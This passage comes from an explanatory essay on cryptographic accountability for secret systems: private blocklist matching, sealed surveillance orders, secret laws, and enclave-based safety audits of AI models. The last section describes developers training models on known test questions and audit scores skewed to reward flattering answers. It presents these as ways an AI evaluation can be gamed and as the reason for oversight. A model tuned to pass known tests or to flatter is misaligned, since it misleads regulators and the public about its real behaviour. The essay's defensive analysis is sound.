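- The phone removes its own power: (*h*^(*AB*))^(1/*A*) = *h*^*B*.

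The same exchange works with numbers small enough to check by hand. Let *h* = 3, *A* = 4 and *B* = 5, with each step keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The phone computes 3^4 = 81 and sends the remainder, 12. The enforcer computes 12^5 and returns the remainder, 18. In this system the powers of 3 repeat every 11 steps, so the phone can undo its fourth power by cubing, because 4 × 3 is one more than 11. The remainder of 18^3 is 13. This is the right value, since 3^5 = 243 also leaves 13, and the phone got it without learning *B* or sending the 3. The enforcer saw only 12, which any other file could have produced with a different *A*. Real systems use numbers of more than 70 digits, which nobody can search by trial and error.

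The phone now computes *C* = H(*h*^*B* ‖ "id") and looks for it in the list. If it finds no match, it sends the file as usual. Otherwise, it derives *K* from *h*^*B*, decrypts the signatures and checks them against the curators' public keys. If a signature is missing or invalid, the phone treats the file as harmless, so an enforcer can't block a file that no curator has signed. Thomas and colleagues call this property proof of origin. If the signatures are valid, the phone blocks the file or warns the user, without telling the enforcer or the curators.

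The phone has to do this for every file it checks. If it first ran a rough local test and asked the enforcer only about suspicious files, the requests themselves would show which users had such files.

### Storage, speed and exact matching

An entry signed by *j* curators takes (256 + 16 + 512*j*)/8 bytes, which is 98 bytes with one signature and 64 more for each additional one. With one signature per entry, a list of 50,000 entries needs about 4.9 megabytes. A list of a million needs about 98 megabytes, close to the 90 megabytes that WhatsApp took up at the time. A list as long as NCMEC's would need about 960 megabytes on every phone. Thomas and colleagues suggest combining several signatures into one of fixed size, or including only the most widespread or most serious items.

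The lookup is fast. Preparing a request and processing the reply together took 0.17 milliseconds on a Pixel 6 Pro and 0.68 on a Pixel 2 XL, a phone from 2017. The server needed 0.076 milliseconds, and each message was 32 bytes. Sending the messages over the network would take far longer than all of this computation.

For lists too long for a phone, Thomas and colleagues describe a second version that keeps the list on the server, sorted into compartments. The phone fetches the compartment it needs without revealing which one to the server, using homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data while it stays encrypted. This version requires much more data transfer and computation. The phone sends about 93 kilobytes per lookup, and the server takes 183 milliseconds for a list of some 54,000 entries and 1.4 seconds for one of 870,000.

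Both versions use SHA-256, which matches only identical files, so changing a single pixel of a listed picture gives it a new hash and evades the list. Companies that look for abuse images use perceptual hashes instead. Educated Guesswork's *End-to-End Encryption and the EU's new proposed CSAM Regulation* explains that these are supposed to give the same value for pictures that look alike, such as a colour photograph and its black-and-white copy. Thomas and colleagues rejected perceptual hashes because researchers have repeatedly made harmless-looking pictures that match a listed hash. Using SHA-256 protects innocent users from such matches, but it limits the protocol to material that offenders pass on unchanged.

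### Who can detect a change

What a person can find out depends on whether she has the log, the app, the file in question or access to the whole collection.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Has the list changed, and when? | Anyone who reads the log |
| Did everyone get the same list? | Anyone who compares checkpoints or relies on witnesses |
| How many entries are new? | Anyone with the app, as long as the enforcer keeps the same *B* |
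| Is this particular file on the list, and who signed it? | Anyone who has the file |
| What are the other entries? | Only an auditor with access to the original files |

Thomas and colleagues call an auditor unprivileged if she has only public data and whatever users choose to show her. She might be a journalist, a judge or any member of the public. She can obtain all the checkpoints, ask the enforcer for consistency proofs between them, and compare their dates with the enforcer's stated timetable. This comparison can expose a hidden version attack, in which the enforcer gives a bad list to a few users and quickly replaces it. The protocol doesn't prevent the attack, but the auditor will see two updates where the timetable allowed one.

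The auditor can also help a user who thinks the enforcer has wrongly blocked a file. The user gives her the file and the decrypted signatures, and she checks the signatures with the curators' public keys. A curator who signed can't later deny it. The user doesn't need the enforcer's cooperation for this, and the auditor can conceal his identity when she publishes the case.

An outsider with a suspicion can test the list without waiting for a complaint. A civil liberties group could look up thousands of lawful political pictures from an ordinary phone, within the limit on requests. The enforcer might recognise the group's phone and return wrong values so that nothing matched. To detect this, the group could mix in files that it knows are listed. The enforcer can't tell which file each request is for, so it would eventually return a wrong value for a known file, and the group would see that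 the file didn't match.

A privileged auditor sees the original files. For any version of the list, she asks the enforcer for the blinded entries and checks that they hash to the value in the log. Then she gets the file behind each entry, recomputes the blinded entry and verifies the signatures. The enforcer can't withhold a file, because she would find an entry without one, and it can't substitute an innocent file, because the hash would differ.

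The auditor must still judge whether each file is harmful, which Thomas and colleagues treat as outside the protocol. They also decline to recommend who the auditor should be. For abuse images, the choice is narrow because few people may lawfully view them, and those people often work for the police or the organisations that compile the lists.

### Curators who fear exposure

No step in the protocol stops a curator from signing a political cartoon. Thomas and colleagues therefore treat curators and enforcers as "covert adversaries", a term from cryptography for parties who may break the rules but don't want to get caught. The protocol is supposed to make cheating risky enough that they won't try.

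Whether it does depends on how many people run into the bad entry. Suppose *n* users try to send the cartoon and each has a probability *q* of complaining publicly. The chance that at least one of them complains is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is 1%, the chance of a complaint is about 10% with ten users and more than 99% with 500. A curator will almost certainly face a complaint for blocking a popular cartoon, but probably not for blocking a leaflet that circulates among ten activists.

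Users may have good reasons not to complain about an entry. A user who complains has to admit that he had the file, which is frightening if the curators have labelled it as child abuse or terrorism. Thomas and colleagues suggest that he could use Tor, a network that hides his internet address. They also warn that the proof of a match could be used as evidence against him if the authorities forced him to unlock his phone. It may be safer for the phone to delete the result at once, but then he has to repeat the lookup before he can complain.

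A complaint must also have consequences. Thomas and colleagues assume that users will report bad entries, that someone will correct them, and that the curators will behave differently afterwards. They expect "significant, albeit known, risks for censorship" if these assumptions fail. Some curators may have little to fear from exposure. If a government openly orders a curator to add a protest song, publishing the curator's signature reveals nothing new.

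Thomas and colleagues also acknowledge that once the software is on every phone, a government could compel the enforcer to block files even for people who had not opted in. They argue that because every phone gets the same list, an expansion of its scope would be "globally identifiable". This seems too strong, since everyone can see from the log that the list has changed, but only people with the file or privileged access can find out what changed. A common list still helps, because a government can't block the song only on the phones of known dissidents. It has to block it for everybody, which makes *n* larger and a complaint more likely.

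The protocol also lets users choose on their phones which curators to trust, if the enforcer's app offers the choice. A user could accept entries from a security firm and ignore those from a ministry. An enforcer under pressure from the ministry might not offer the choice.

### Three checks on a secret hash set

Google's protocol reveals a match only to the phone, whereas Apple's plan would have revealed matches to the company once an account had enough of them. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) addresses systems like the one Apple planned, in which a service learns about matching content but nothing about the rest, and users can't see the list. Two of the three researchers had built such a system. A submission by all three to a US government inquiry on privacy technology (Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler, 2022) cites a newspaper article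 in which those two "concluded the tech was dangerous". The submission also calls for research into making private systems accountable without weakening their privacy.

Scheffler and colleagues sort the criticism of these systems into distrust of the hash set and distrust of the software that uses it. They accept that technology alone can't fully resolve either, but propose protocols for three public checks:

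- Outside groups certify that they approve the hash set.
- The operator proves that a particular lawful item is not in the set.
- Users eventually learn if the system has falsely matched their content.

The first check resembles the curators' signatures in Google's protocol. The approving groups should have different interests, because signatures from a dozen groups that depend on the same ministry provide little more assurance than one. Ordinary users don't need to see the images, but they need to know which groups signed and what those groups examined, because a group that approves a list of hashes without looking at the images certifies very little.

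The second check is harder to build. *Primary-Secondary-Resolver Membership Proof*, a paper on proofs about sets whose contents are secret, explains that proving membership is easy because the set's owner can sign every member in advance. The owner can't sign every absent item in advance. *An Efficient Dynamic and Distributed RSA Accumulator* (2009) describes a simple solution, in which the owner sorts the hashes and signs each pair of neighbours. If 455 and 830 are neighbours, the signature on that pair proves that 500 is absent.

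On a secret list, each of these proofs would reveal two real entries, and someone who requested enough of them could collect most of the list. The proof must hide the neighbours. With a blinded list like Google's, the enforcer could publish *h*^*B* for the lawful item, with a zero-knowledge proof that it had used the same *B* as in its other answers. Anyone could then compute the blinded entry and confirm that it isn't on the list. An ordinary lookup gives the person who runs it the same information, but she has to trust that the enforcer answered correctly, and she can't use the result to convince anyone else.

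The third check is needed because matches are secret. In Google's protocol, a user notices when his phone blocks a holiday picture. If the phone reports matches to the service instead, he may never learn that it flagged the picture and that a stranger looked at it. He can't complain about a mistake he doesn't know about, and outsiders can't count such mistakes. The delayed notice helps to correct the system but does not prevent the intrusion.

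Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical, efficient and compatible with existing systems of this kind. The paper's accompanying code, CITP's *public-verification* (2021), applies them to Apple's protocol. The code uses zero-knowledge proofs and BLS signatures, which allow several groups' signatures to be combined into one short value.

### Version 3 on a secret list

Suppose the regulator's query set is a secret list of 2,000 documents that explain how to make biological weapons. Its program runs on the sealed machine and counts the accounts that have pasted one of them into a conversation. A public health agency and a biosecurity institute act as curators, and the regulator is the enforcer. The program ignores any entry that the curators haven't both signed. In version 3 of the list, the regulator adds 40 handbooks and leaflets that political organisers use.

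If the regulator adds the new entries on its own, the program skips them because the curators haven't signed them, so the regulator counts no organisers. The signature-checking code must also be logged and attested, or the regulator can remove the check. Thomas and colleagues allow for this by letting the enforcer include a hash of the software in the same log entry as the list.

Now suppose the curators agree to the expansion. The regulator may have convinced them that the new documents are relevant, or it may pay for most of their work. Both sign all 40 entries. The signatures are valid, the log is consistent, and everyone sees the same new hash. If the blinded list is public, a monitor can see that it grew from 2,000 entries to 2,040. But it may have grown by 35 the month before because the curators found new weapons manuals, and the monitor can't tell the two updates apart.

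In Google's setting, the organisers would soon have noticed because their phones would have blocked the handbook, and they could have taken the curators' signatures to a newspaper. The regulator's program blocks nothing and only adds one to a count, so nothing prompts the organisers to complain. In the formula above, *q* is close to zero, and the number of people who have the handbook makes no difference. Two curators who care about their reputations may therefore sign entries they would never have signed for a blocklist on people's phones. Thomas and colleagues designed their protocol for blocking and warned that automatic reporting would break its guarantees. A regulator that borrowed only the signatures and the log would lose most of the deterrent.

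Letting the public look up documents would restore some oversight of a secret blocklist, but people who want to make weapons could use the same lookups to find out which manuals were safe to paste. Scheffler and colleagues' proof of absence fits better, because the regulator can choose which documents to give proofs for. If a trade union asks about its handbook and the handbook is on the list, the regulator can't produce a valid proof that it is absent, whatever the curators have agreed.

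The union has to think of asking, though, and the regulator must be free to refuse some requests, because otherwise weapon makers will send theirs too. A refusal would then be ambiguous. The regulator could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a public collection of lawful texts, such as party manifestos, union handbooks and religious works, and proving with every update that none of them is on the list. It could not then publish version 3 without a gap in its proofs. With exact matching, however, the regulator could still list last year's edition of the handbook while proving that this year's was absent, so the collection would need to include old editions and common variants.

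The notice to falsely matched users would not help the organisers. A false match is one that the regulator and the curators did not intend, but here the program has found exactly the documents they put on the list.

A privileged auditor would catch version 3 most reliably, since she has to see a document for each of the 2,040 entries. Like any appointed reader, she should be independent of the regulator and see the documents before the program runs. Secrecy may prevent her from quoting the documents, but she could still publish the number of entries on each subject. A table showing 2,000 weapons manuals and 40 documents on political organising would alert the public without helping anyone avoid the list.

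All of these checks require the query set to be a list. If the regulator scores accounts with a neural network instead, there are no separate entries for curators to sign or an auditor to account for. The regulator could prove that the network gives one union handbook a low score, but a slightly different handbook might still get a high one.

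## Sealed surveillance orders and secret laws: publish a commitment now, the text later

A surveillance order usually needs to stay secret only while the investigation lasts, unlike a list of abuse images, which has to stay secret permanently. A suspect who learns that detectives are reading his email will stop writing incriminating messages, but a year after the case closes there is rarely any reason to hide the order. A commitment suits a temporary secret like this because an official can publish it on the day the order takes effect and reveal the text once the case is over. Cryptographers have worked out how courts could do this, and have proposed something similar for laws that the public isn't allowed to read.

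### Seals that nobody lifts

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a 1986 US law, lets investigators obtain people's emails, phone records and locations from the companies that hold them. Many of these requests need an order from a federal magistrate judge, who often seals the order from the public and forbids the company to tell the customer.

Stephen Smith, a magistrate judge in Houston, reports in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2012) that from 1995 to 2007 the judges of his division sealed 3,886 surveillance orders "until further order of the court". In 2008, 99.8% were still sealed, long after the investigations had ended. Judges almost never issued the further order because they rarely had reason to look at an old file again. Smith began to limit his own seals to 180 days, with extensions if the investigation was still going on or there was another good reason.

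He estimated that federal courts issued more than 30,000 electronic surveillance orders in 2006. The figure is rough because he extrapolated from the records of a few districts, but nobody had a better one.

The secrecy also kept higher courts from correcting mistakes. The person under surveillance can't appeal an order they don't know about. The company knows about the order, but complying costs less than appealing. The government has a reason to appeal only when a judge turns it down, and even then it may not want to risk a precedent. As a result, no appeals court ruled on the legal standard for tracking a mobile phone until 2010, although magistrate judges had been issuing tens of thousands of such orders a year.

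Smith proposed a one-page public cover sheet for every order, listing the agency, the legal power it relied on, the type of data and the length of the seal, but not the target's name. People could then count the orders and ask for each one when its seal expired. A cover sheet can't prove that the order a court eventually releases is the one the judge signed, or that the police and the company followed it.

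### One order, from signature to unsealing

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a system called AUDIT to fill those gaps. It assumes that judges will follow the procedure but may forget when a seal expires, and that police and companies may cheat. The paper mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

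Suppose detectives want the emails in one account. Under AUDIT, the order goes through these steps:

1. The detectives apply to a judge, as they do now.
2. The judge signs an order and posts a commitment to it in a public append-only log. She must also post the date on which the seal expires, and can add other details from Smith's cover sheet.
3. The detectives post a commitment to the request they are about to send to the email company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits an order. They then send the company the request and the order.
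4. The company checks the judge's digital signature and compares the request with the detectives' commitment in the log. If either check fails, it hands over nothing.
5. The company posts a commitment to the data it is handing over, with a proof that the data falls within the order, and sends the data.
6. After the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge for the order. She releases the text and the random string she used in the commitment, and the person who asked checks them against the log.

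The Brooklyn scheme would have been much harder under these rules. The prosecutor would have needed the judge's private signing key and couldn't have proved that the request matched a judge's commitment if no judge had posted one.

Outsiders learn about a sealed order in stages. On the first day, they can see that a judge has issued an order and when they may ask to read it. A little later, they can see that the police have used it. They don't learn whose account the order covers until the judge unseals it, and the commitments of the police and the company may never be opened.

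Even this much may help a criminal. In a district with little crime, news that a particular judge has approved surveillance could alert a gang. Frankle and colleagues suggest that judges could use a type of signature that shows some judge in the region signed, but not which one.

### What the proofs show and what they cost

The proof in step 3 compares two commitments. The judge commits to the email address *m*₁ with a random string *r*₁, and the detectives commit to the address *m*₂ in their request with another string, *r*₂:

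- *c*₁ = H(*m*₁ ‖ *r*₁)
- *c*₂ = H(*m*₂ ‖ *r*₂)

Everyone can see *c*₁ and *c*₂. The detectives prove that they know addresses and strings that produce these two values, and that *m*₁ = *m*₂. They need the judge's string to do this, so she includes it in the sealed order.

This links the request to one particular order, which may reveal too much. In a version that reveals less, the detectives prove only that their address matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders.

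Frankle and colleagues tested both versions on a computer with 16 processor cores. Each proof was 287 bytes. Creating one took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, far less than the hours or days that the paperwork for an order can take. Checking the simple version took a few milliseconds, and checking a match against 1,000 orders took about a third of a second.

These proofs require a set of public keys generated in advance from random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The paper suggests that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the keys together. Forgery is then impossible as long as at least one of them is honest and destroys its numbers.

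The tests covered less than the six steps require. The longest text was 1,232 bytes, enough for an address and a few paragraphs, and the proofs showed only that someone knew a committed text or that two committed texts were equal. The proof in step 5, that the company handed over only what the order allowed, would have to cover a whole mailbox. AUDIT's design requires this proof, but the experiments do not show that it is practical.

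### Totals from sealed records

Smith also complained that neither Congress nor the public could tell how much surveillance was going on. AUDIT lets courts calculate totals using secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their private numbers without showing them to one another. If every judge instead sent her figures to a central office, that office would hold sensitive details from every court.

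Each judge splits her number into random-looking shares and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts. In a small example with two judges and three appeals courts, Judge A has issued 7 orders for Google data and Judge B has issued 12. Each judge picks shares whose sum ends in her own number.

| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Sum | Last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 50 | 39 | 18 | 107 | 07 |
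| Judge B | 81 | 6 | 25 | 112 | 12 |
| Both | 131 | 45 | 43 | 219 | 19 |

Each court adds up its own column, and the three results together give the right total, 19. Courts 1 and 2 could combine their shares and still learn nothing about Judge A's number, because it could be anything from 0 to 99 depending on the share they haven't seen. With twelve courts, the judges' figures stay private as long as one court remains honest.

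Frankle and colleagues timed the calculation using invented figures, with all the parties running on one machine. When every judge took a full part, a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes, and the time grew with the square of the number of judges. The US has about 900 federal judges. When twelve appeals courts did the calculation instead, a total for 1,000 judges took under 20 seconds after the courts received the judges' shares, and judges could go offline once they had sent them. Harder questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders for Google data, took tens of minutes in the larger tests. Real courts, using separate machines, would need more time, but they would publish such totals only once or twice a year.

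The method guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but AUDIT relies on the judges to report the figures honestly. Outsiders could check the simplest total by counting the commitments in the log.

Correct totals may still leave out what people most want to know. US courts have published annual wiretap reports for years without counting how often police used hacking tools. According to SC Media's *U.S. judiciary to publicly disclose use of hacking tools in wiretaps* (2026), they will start counting this in a report due in 2029, after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden. The count will include only the interception of live communications, not cases in which police break into a device to copy stored files. Totals show only the categories someone chose to count. A count of orders by type of crime, for example, would not show that one order covered ten years of a journalist's email.

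### SAMPL: naming the party that exceeded an order

Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2019) object in *SAMPL* that AUDIT depends on police and companies to post entries regularly and to report each other's cheating. Either may forget, and a company may be afraid to report the police. The paper also argues that AUDIT's proofs show only that the police know what the order says, not that they obey it. This second objection is a little unfair, since a proof that two addresses match does show that the committed request names the right account. But AUDIT's tested proofs would not reveal that a company had given the police too many emails from that account.

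SAMPL puts an independent body, the Enforcer, between the police and the company. Suppose an order covers one account for March. If the police ask for emails from January to March, the Enforcer compares the dates with the order and blocks the request, and the police are at fault. If the police ask only for March but the company also supplies emails from February, the Enforcer blocks the reply, and the company is at fault. The Enforcer treats the first few failures as possible mistakes, but once they reach a set number, it informs the judge and can name the offender in the public log.

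The Enforcer sees dates and a code name for the account, but not the owner's identity or the text of the emails, which stay encrypted. The company later gives the police the key directly.

The customer's own software signs a hash of each batch of emails as it is stored, so that the company can't invent or alter them. An ordinary desktop computer took about ten seconds to check a reply that covered 30 customers over 50 days. That is fast enough, but email services would have to change how they work for all customers, since nobody knows in advance who will come under suspicion.

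The Enforcer must also be honest. Panwar and colleagues propose giving this role to the inspectors general who already audit government agencies. For the FBI, that would be an office of the Justice Department, which the FBI is part of. That office has published harsh findings about the FBI, so it has some independence. But it now investigates after the fact, whereas under SAMPL it would have to approve every exchange, and an auditor who has approved thousands of exchanges may be reluctant to find fault with them later.

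### Orders that never reach the log

Every check so far starts from an entry in the log. Frankle and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot make the log match what happened. If either the detectives or the company omit an entry, the other can report the omission. But if the two agree to keep quiet, the log contains no sign of the omission. SAMPL has the same weakness, because it assumes that the police and the company communicate only through the Enforcer.

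Companies have complied with such requests before. Panwar and colleagues cite a Justice Department report that found phone company employees had given customers' records to the FBI after only a spoken request or an email. The employees believed the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations.

As a last resort, AUDIT relies on trial judges, who should check that evidence from a company has matching entries in the log. This check protects only people who go on trial. As Smith points out, law-abiding people who are never charged never find out about the surveillance, and without a trial, no judge would look for a missing entry.

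A missing entry is also hard to notice without a full list to compare the log with. When the journalist Jason Leopold asked a court to unseal old surveillance records, federal prosecutors in Washington could not supply a complete list of case numbers. According to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, other parts of the Justice Department had obtained orders there without involving the prosecutors' office. A single log for all agencies would at least have given Leopold a starting point.

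The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. The letter obliges a company to hand over certain customer records and forbids it to mention the letter. In SAMPL, the FBI would post the letter itself, and the Enforcer could check that it covered records of calls and not their content, but not whether national security was really at stake.

The most promising defence is for data holders to refuse to act without a log entry, as in step 4 of AUDIT. Staff at an email company might still give in to a detective who sounded urgent, so the refusal would be more reliable if the law punished companies for handing over data without a matching entry.

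### Laws that the public can't read

A surveillance order applies a law, and sometimes the law is secret too. Goldwasser and Park (2017) begin *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* with Kafka's complaint that it is painful to be ruled by laws one does not know. They had in mind the growth of classified rules in the US after the September 2001 attacks. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for example, works in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

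In this scheme, officials record their actions in a public log, in a form that hides the contents, and attach zero-knowledge proofs that the records comply with the rules. The rules can be hidden too. Roughly, the proof then shows that the record behind commitment A satisfies the rule behind commitment B.

| What the public can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|
| A record exists, and nobody has back-dated it | What the record contains |
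| The record complies with the hidden rule | What the rule is |
| Officials have accounted for any deletion | What they deleted |

The records would stay secret even if computers became much more powerful. This matters for national security files, which may have to stay secret for longer than anyone can predict advances in code-breaking. Goldwasser and Park also describe a version in which an agency pays a fee that depends on a record's contents, such as a fine for breaking a regulation, without revealing those contents. The full scheme could run on the Ethereum blockchain, and a simpler version with weaker guarantees could run on Bitcoin.

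The ban on back-dating is the most useful part. An agency that has read the wrong person's email can't write a rule afterwards that permits it and claim the rule was already in force. But if the hidden rule is "agents may read any account", every proof is valid because every record satisfies the rule. The public would know that officials obey their rule but not whether it restrains them, so someone outside the agency, such as a legislative committee, would still have to read it.

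### Openings that come late

AUDIT's procedure lets the judge refuse to open an order, with or without an explanation. Cryptography can prevent her from releasing a false text, but it cannot force her to release the order.

This can happen even when a law sets the date, as a dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows. The US government must declassify certain opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court by a deadline. On 24 September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline for one opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier. A month later the opinion was still secret. Two Democratic senators accused the administration of illegally withholding it from Congress until lawmakers renewed a surveillance programme, according to a summary of WIRED's reporting, *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About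 How It Spies on Americans* (2026).

A commitment to the opinion would not have led to its release. The public deadline was more useful because it let a reporter and two senators point out that the government was late. This is a good reason for AUDIT to make the expiry date the one detail a judge must always post.

Congress has been considering a similar remedy. A bill that two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced in February 2026 would require courts to publish basic data about surveillance orders online and eventually unseal the orders. According to a summary from Senator Wyden's office (2026), to extend a seal the government would have to give specific facts showing that unsealing the order would cause harm that redaction could not prevent. Anyone could challenge a seal, and the government would pay the costs if it lost. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

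No court or agency appears to have adopted AUDIT, SAMPL or the secret-laws scheme by December 2026. AUDIT came closest. The team was exploring a prototype with particular federal judges, according to MIT's announcement, *MIT CSAIL's cryptographic system encourages transparency w/public log of data requests* (2018), and Smith hoped that court administrators would adopt it. Goldwasser has since worked on related ideas, including a way to prove facts about secret police software to a court. *Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) also took this method as far as a proof of concept. Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle, given AUDIT's timings. Courts that can't produce a list of their own sealed orders would have to reform their record-keeping first.

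### A secret query with an opening date

A regulator that discloses its algorithmic tools risks making them easy to evade, as Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, observe. Instead of publishing its suspicious phrases, the regulator in the bioweapons example could post the following in the log on the day a query starts:

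- a commitment to the query
- its subject, such as "biological weapons", and the legal provision it relies on
- the date on which the regulator will open it, say 18 months later
- a zero-knowledge proof that the program releases no count for a group of fewer than 100 accounts

The sealed machine would recompute the commitment from the query it received, and the company's server would release the key to the records only if that commitment was in the log. Missing log entries are a smaller problem here than in a police investigation, because software decides whether to release the key and no employee can be persuaded to make an exception.

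With these entries, outsiders would notice version 4 before it ran, because the regulator could not produce the proof about group size. They would notice version 2 just as early if the regulator published its threshold, which would reveal little to people seeking weapons. They would not notice version 3, because the regulator could label the query on political organising "biological weapons", and nobody could tell that the label was false until the opening date. By then the regulator could have produced 18 monthly tables of organisers.

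Opening the commitment would still prove who had lied and when. Whether that deters anyone depends on the delay. An official who expects to be in the same job when the query is opened in 18 months has reason to fear exposure, but would not if they expected it to stay closed for 20 years.

The date has to belong to each query, not to each version of the list. Otherwise the regulator could reset the date by changing a comma every 17 months and logging the result as a new version. If it committed to every query separately, an unchanged query would keep its original date, and the equality proof from AUDIT could show that a query in the new list matched one in the old list.

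The regulator might also refuse to open a query, or claim to have lost the random string. A rule could require it to split the text and the string into shares for five institutions, so that any three could reconstruct both. The regulator could then no longer block the opening by itself, but any three of the institutions could leak the query early.

Extensions would be the hardest part to get right. A police investigation ends, but a phrase that identifies people seeking bioweapons may stay useful for decades, so the regulator would have an honest reason to ask for more time at each unsealing date. If it could grant its own extensions, its queries would probably stay sealed, as the Houston orders did. A privacy commissioner could instead read the query and decide. She would have good grounds to extend the seal on a phrase from a weapons manual, but not on one from a union leaflet.

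## Safety audits of AI models: logging the test code and its results

An auditor can't publish a safety test for AI models while anyone still relies on it, because a developer who has the questions can train its model to answer them well, and the score is then poor evidence of how the model behaves the rest of the time. The developer also needs to keep its model secret, because a thief who copied it would get what the developer paid to train. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in an enclave, so that the developer and the auditor don't see each other's files, and recording the result in a public log.

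In a safety audit, the private data is the model. The audit code is the program that questions the model and grades its answers, and the query set is the list of questions. An auditor and a regulator agree on both before the procedure begins, which makes them the rule-setters. The log does not record how they reached their agreement.

### From upload to answer

The design has three protocols, which start in much the same way. An enclave loads published software and attests to it. Anyone sending the enclave a file first checks the attestation and then encrypts the file for that enclave, as phones running WhatsApp do.

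1. Preparation, which is optional, shrinks a model that is too big to test. The developer uploads the full model, and the enclave quantises it, which means storing each of its numbers with fewer bits. The enclave returns the small model to the developer and publishes the hashes of both versions, so that others can check that the small one came from the large one.
2. For the audit, the developer uploads the model, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where hostile code in either upload can't tamper with the rest of the system. It then publishes a single overall result and an attestation that ties this result to the hashes of the model and the test.
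3. When the model goes into use, another enclave downloads these attestations from the log. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if its hash doesn't match the audited one. A user sends an encrypted question and gets back an answer with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit result. If the answer is harmful, she can show it to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

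The audit pseudocode has a small flaw. The enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the result separately. Unless an implementation adds the result to the signed values, somebody could attach a false score to a genuine attestation.

A more basic limitation is that the user may be talking to the full model when the auditor tested only the small one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the test of the small model as a valid approximation. The attestation would also have to cover any system prompt, since a prompt like Grok's can change the answers without changing the model's hash.

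### A small model on slow hardware

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time offered only ordinary processors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small, openly available model from Meta, quantised to store each number in 4 bits. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice exam questions, documents to summarise, and chat messages that include attempts to provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model without an enclave and the unquantised model on a graphics processor. Speed and price are per token, a fragment of text about four characters long.

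| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Dollars per 100,000 tokens | 5.80 | 2.61 | 3.01 | 0.12 |
| Exam questions correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summary (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's text gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times the graphics processor's, but the figures in the table give about 48 times (5.80 ÷ 0.12). The lower number matches the four-core processor without an enclave (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The enclave roughly doubles the cost, mainly because it needs a larger machine, and the rest of the gap comes from not using a graphics processor. A million-token audit would cost $58 instead of $1.20, which any regulator could afford. The delay is a bigger drawback, since the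 audit would take over six days instead of less than an hour and a half.

The small model seems noticeably worse on the exam questions, though some of the gap may come from the marking, because its score rises to 57.4% without the answers the marking program couldn't read. The toxicity scores are too close to compare. A rate of 2.4% means 12 toxic replies in 500, and a model with a true rate anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.2% could easily produce that number. The same small model scored 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% on three set-ups, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the randomness in how it picks its words. Readers of the log should therefore not read much into a small change in a score, even if every hash is correct.

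Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics processors with enclave features would bring the overhead down to about five times. Newer prototypes have done better. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Nvidia H100 with an Intel processor to attest to tests, fine-tuning and chat sessions, with an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. To handle data sets too large for the enclave's memory, the enclave reads records from an outside disk in random order and computes a hash that doesn't depend on their order, so a developer or auditor can't swap records midway without changing the hash.

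Large models need several graphics processors at once. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed this as something enclaves could not yet handle. In July, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) covered only a single H100 and found a fairly steady loss of speed. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reported that Nvidia's next generation could also encrypt the links between processors and, with some tuning, ran models almost as fast as without protection. Lost speed is therefore no longer a good reason to avoid such audits, though the known weaknesses of enclaves remain.

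### One new hash, many possible changes

Suppose the regulator in the bioweapons example tests the company's model as well as its usage records. The test consists of 500 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the score is the percentage that the model refuses. In January the log shows a hash of the model, a hash of the test and a score of 96%. In July it shows hashes of a new model and a new test, and a score of 99%.

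The company will announce that its model has become safer, but the auditor may have written easier questions. Or the auditor may have replaced 100 of the requests with questions about the governing party and given marks for flattering answers, or corrected a bug in the marking program. As with WhatsApp's prompts, readers can't tell from the new hash which change was made. Because one hash covers both the code and the questions, they can't even tell which of the two has changed.

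The political questions could do harm even if nobody at the company read them. A company can submit several variants of its model and release the one that scores highest. If flattering answers score higher, the company will tend to pick the more flattering model without knowing why it did well.

Outsiders can still learn from the hashes. If two companies' entries have the same test hash, both took the same test, so a regulator can't secretly give a favoured company an easier one. If a company's test hash stays the same while its score changes, the reason must be the model or chance. The auditor could also run the January and July tests on the January model. A higher score on the July test would suggest that the test got easier, but readers still wouldn't know what the test contains.

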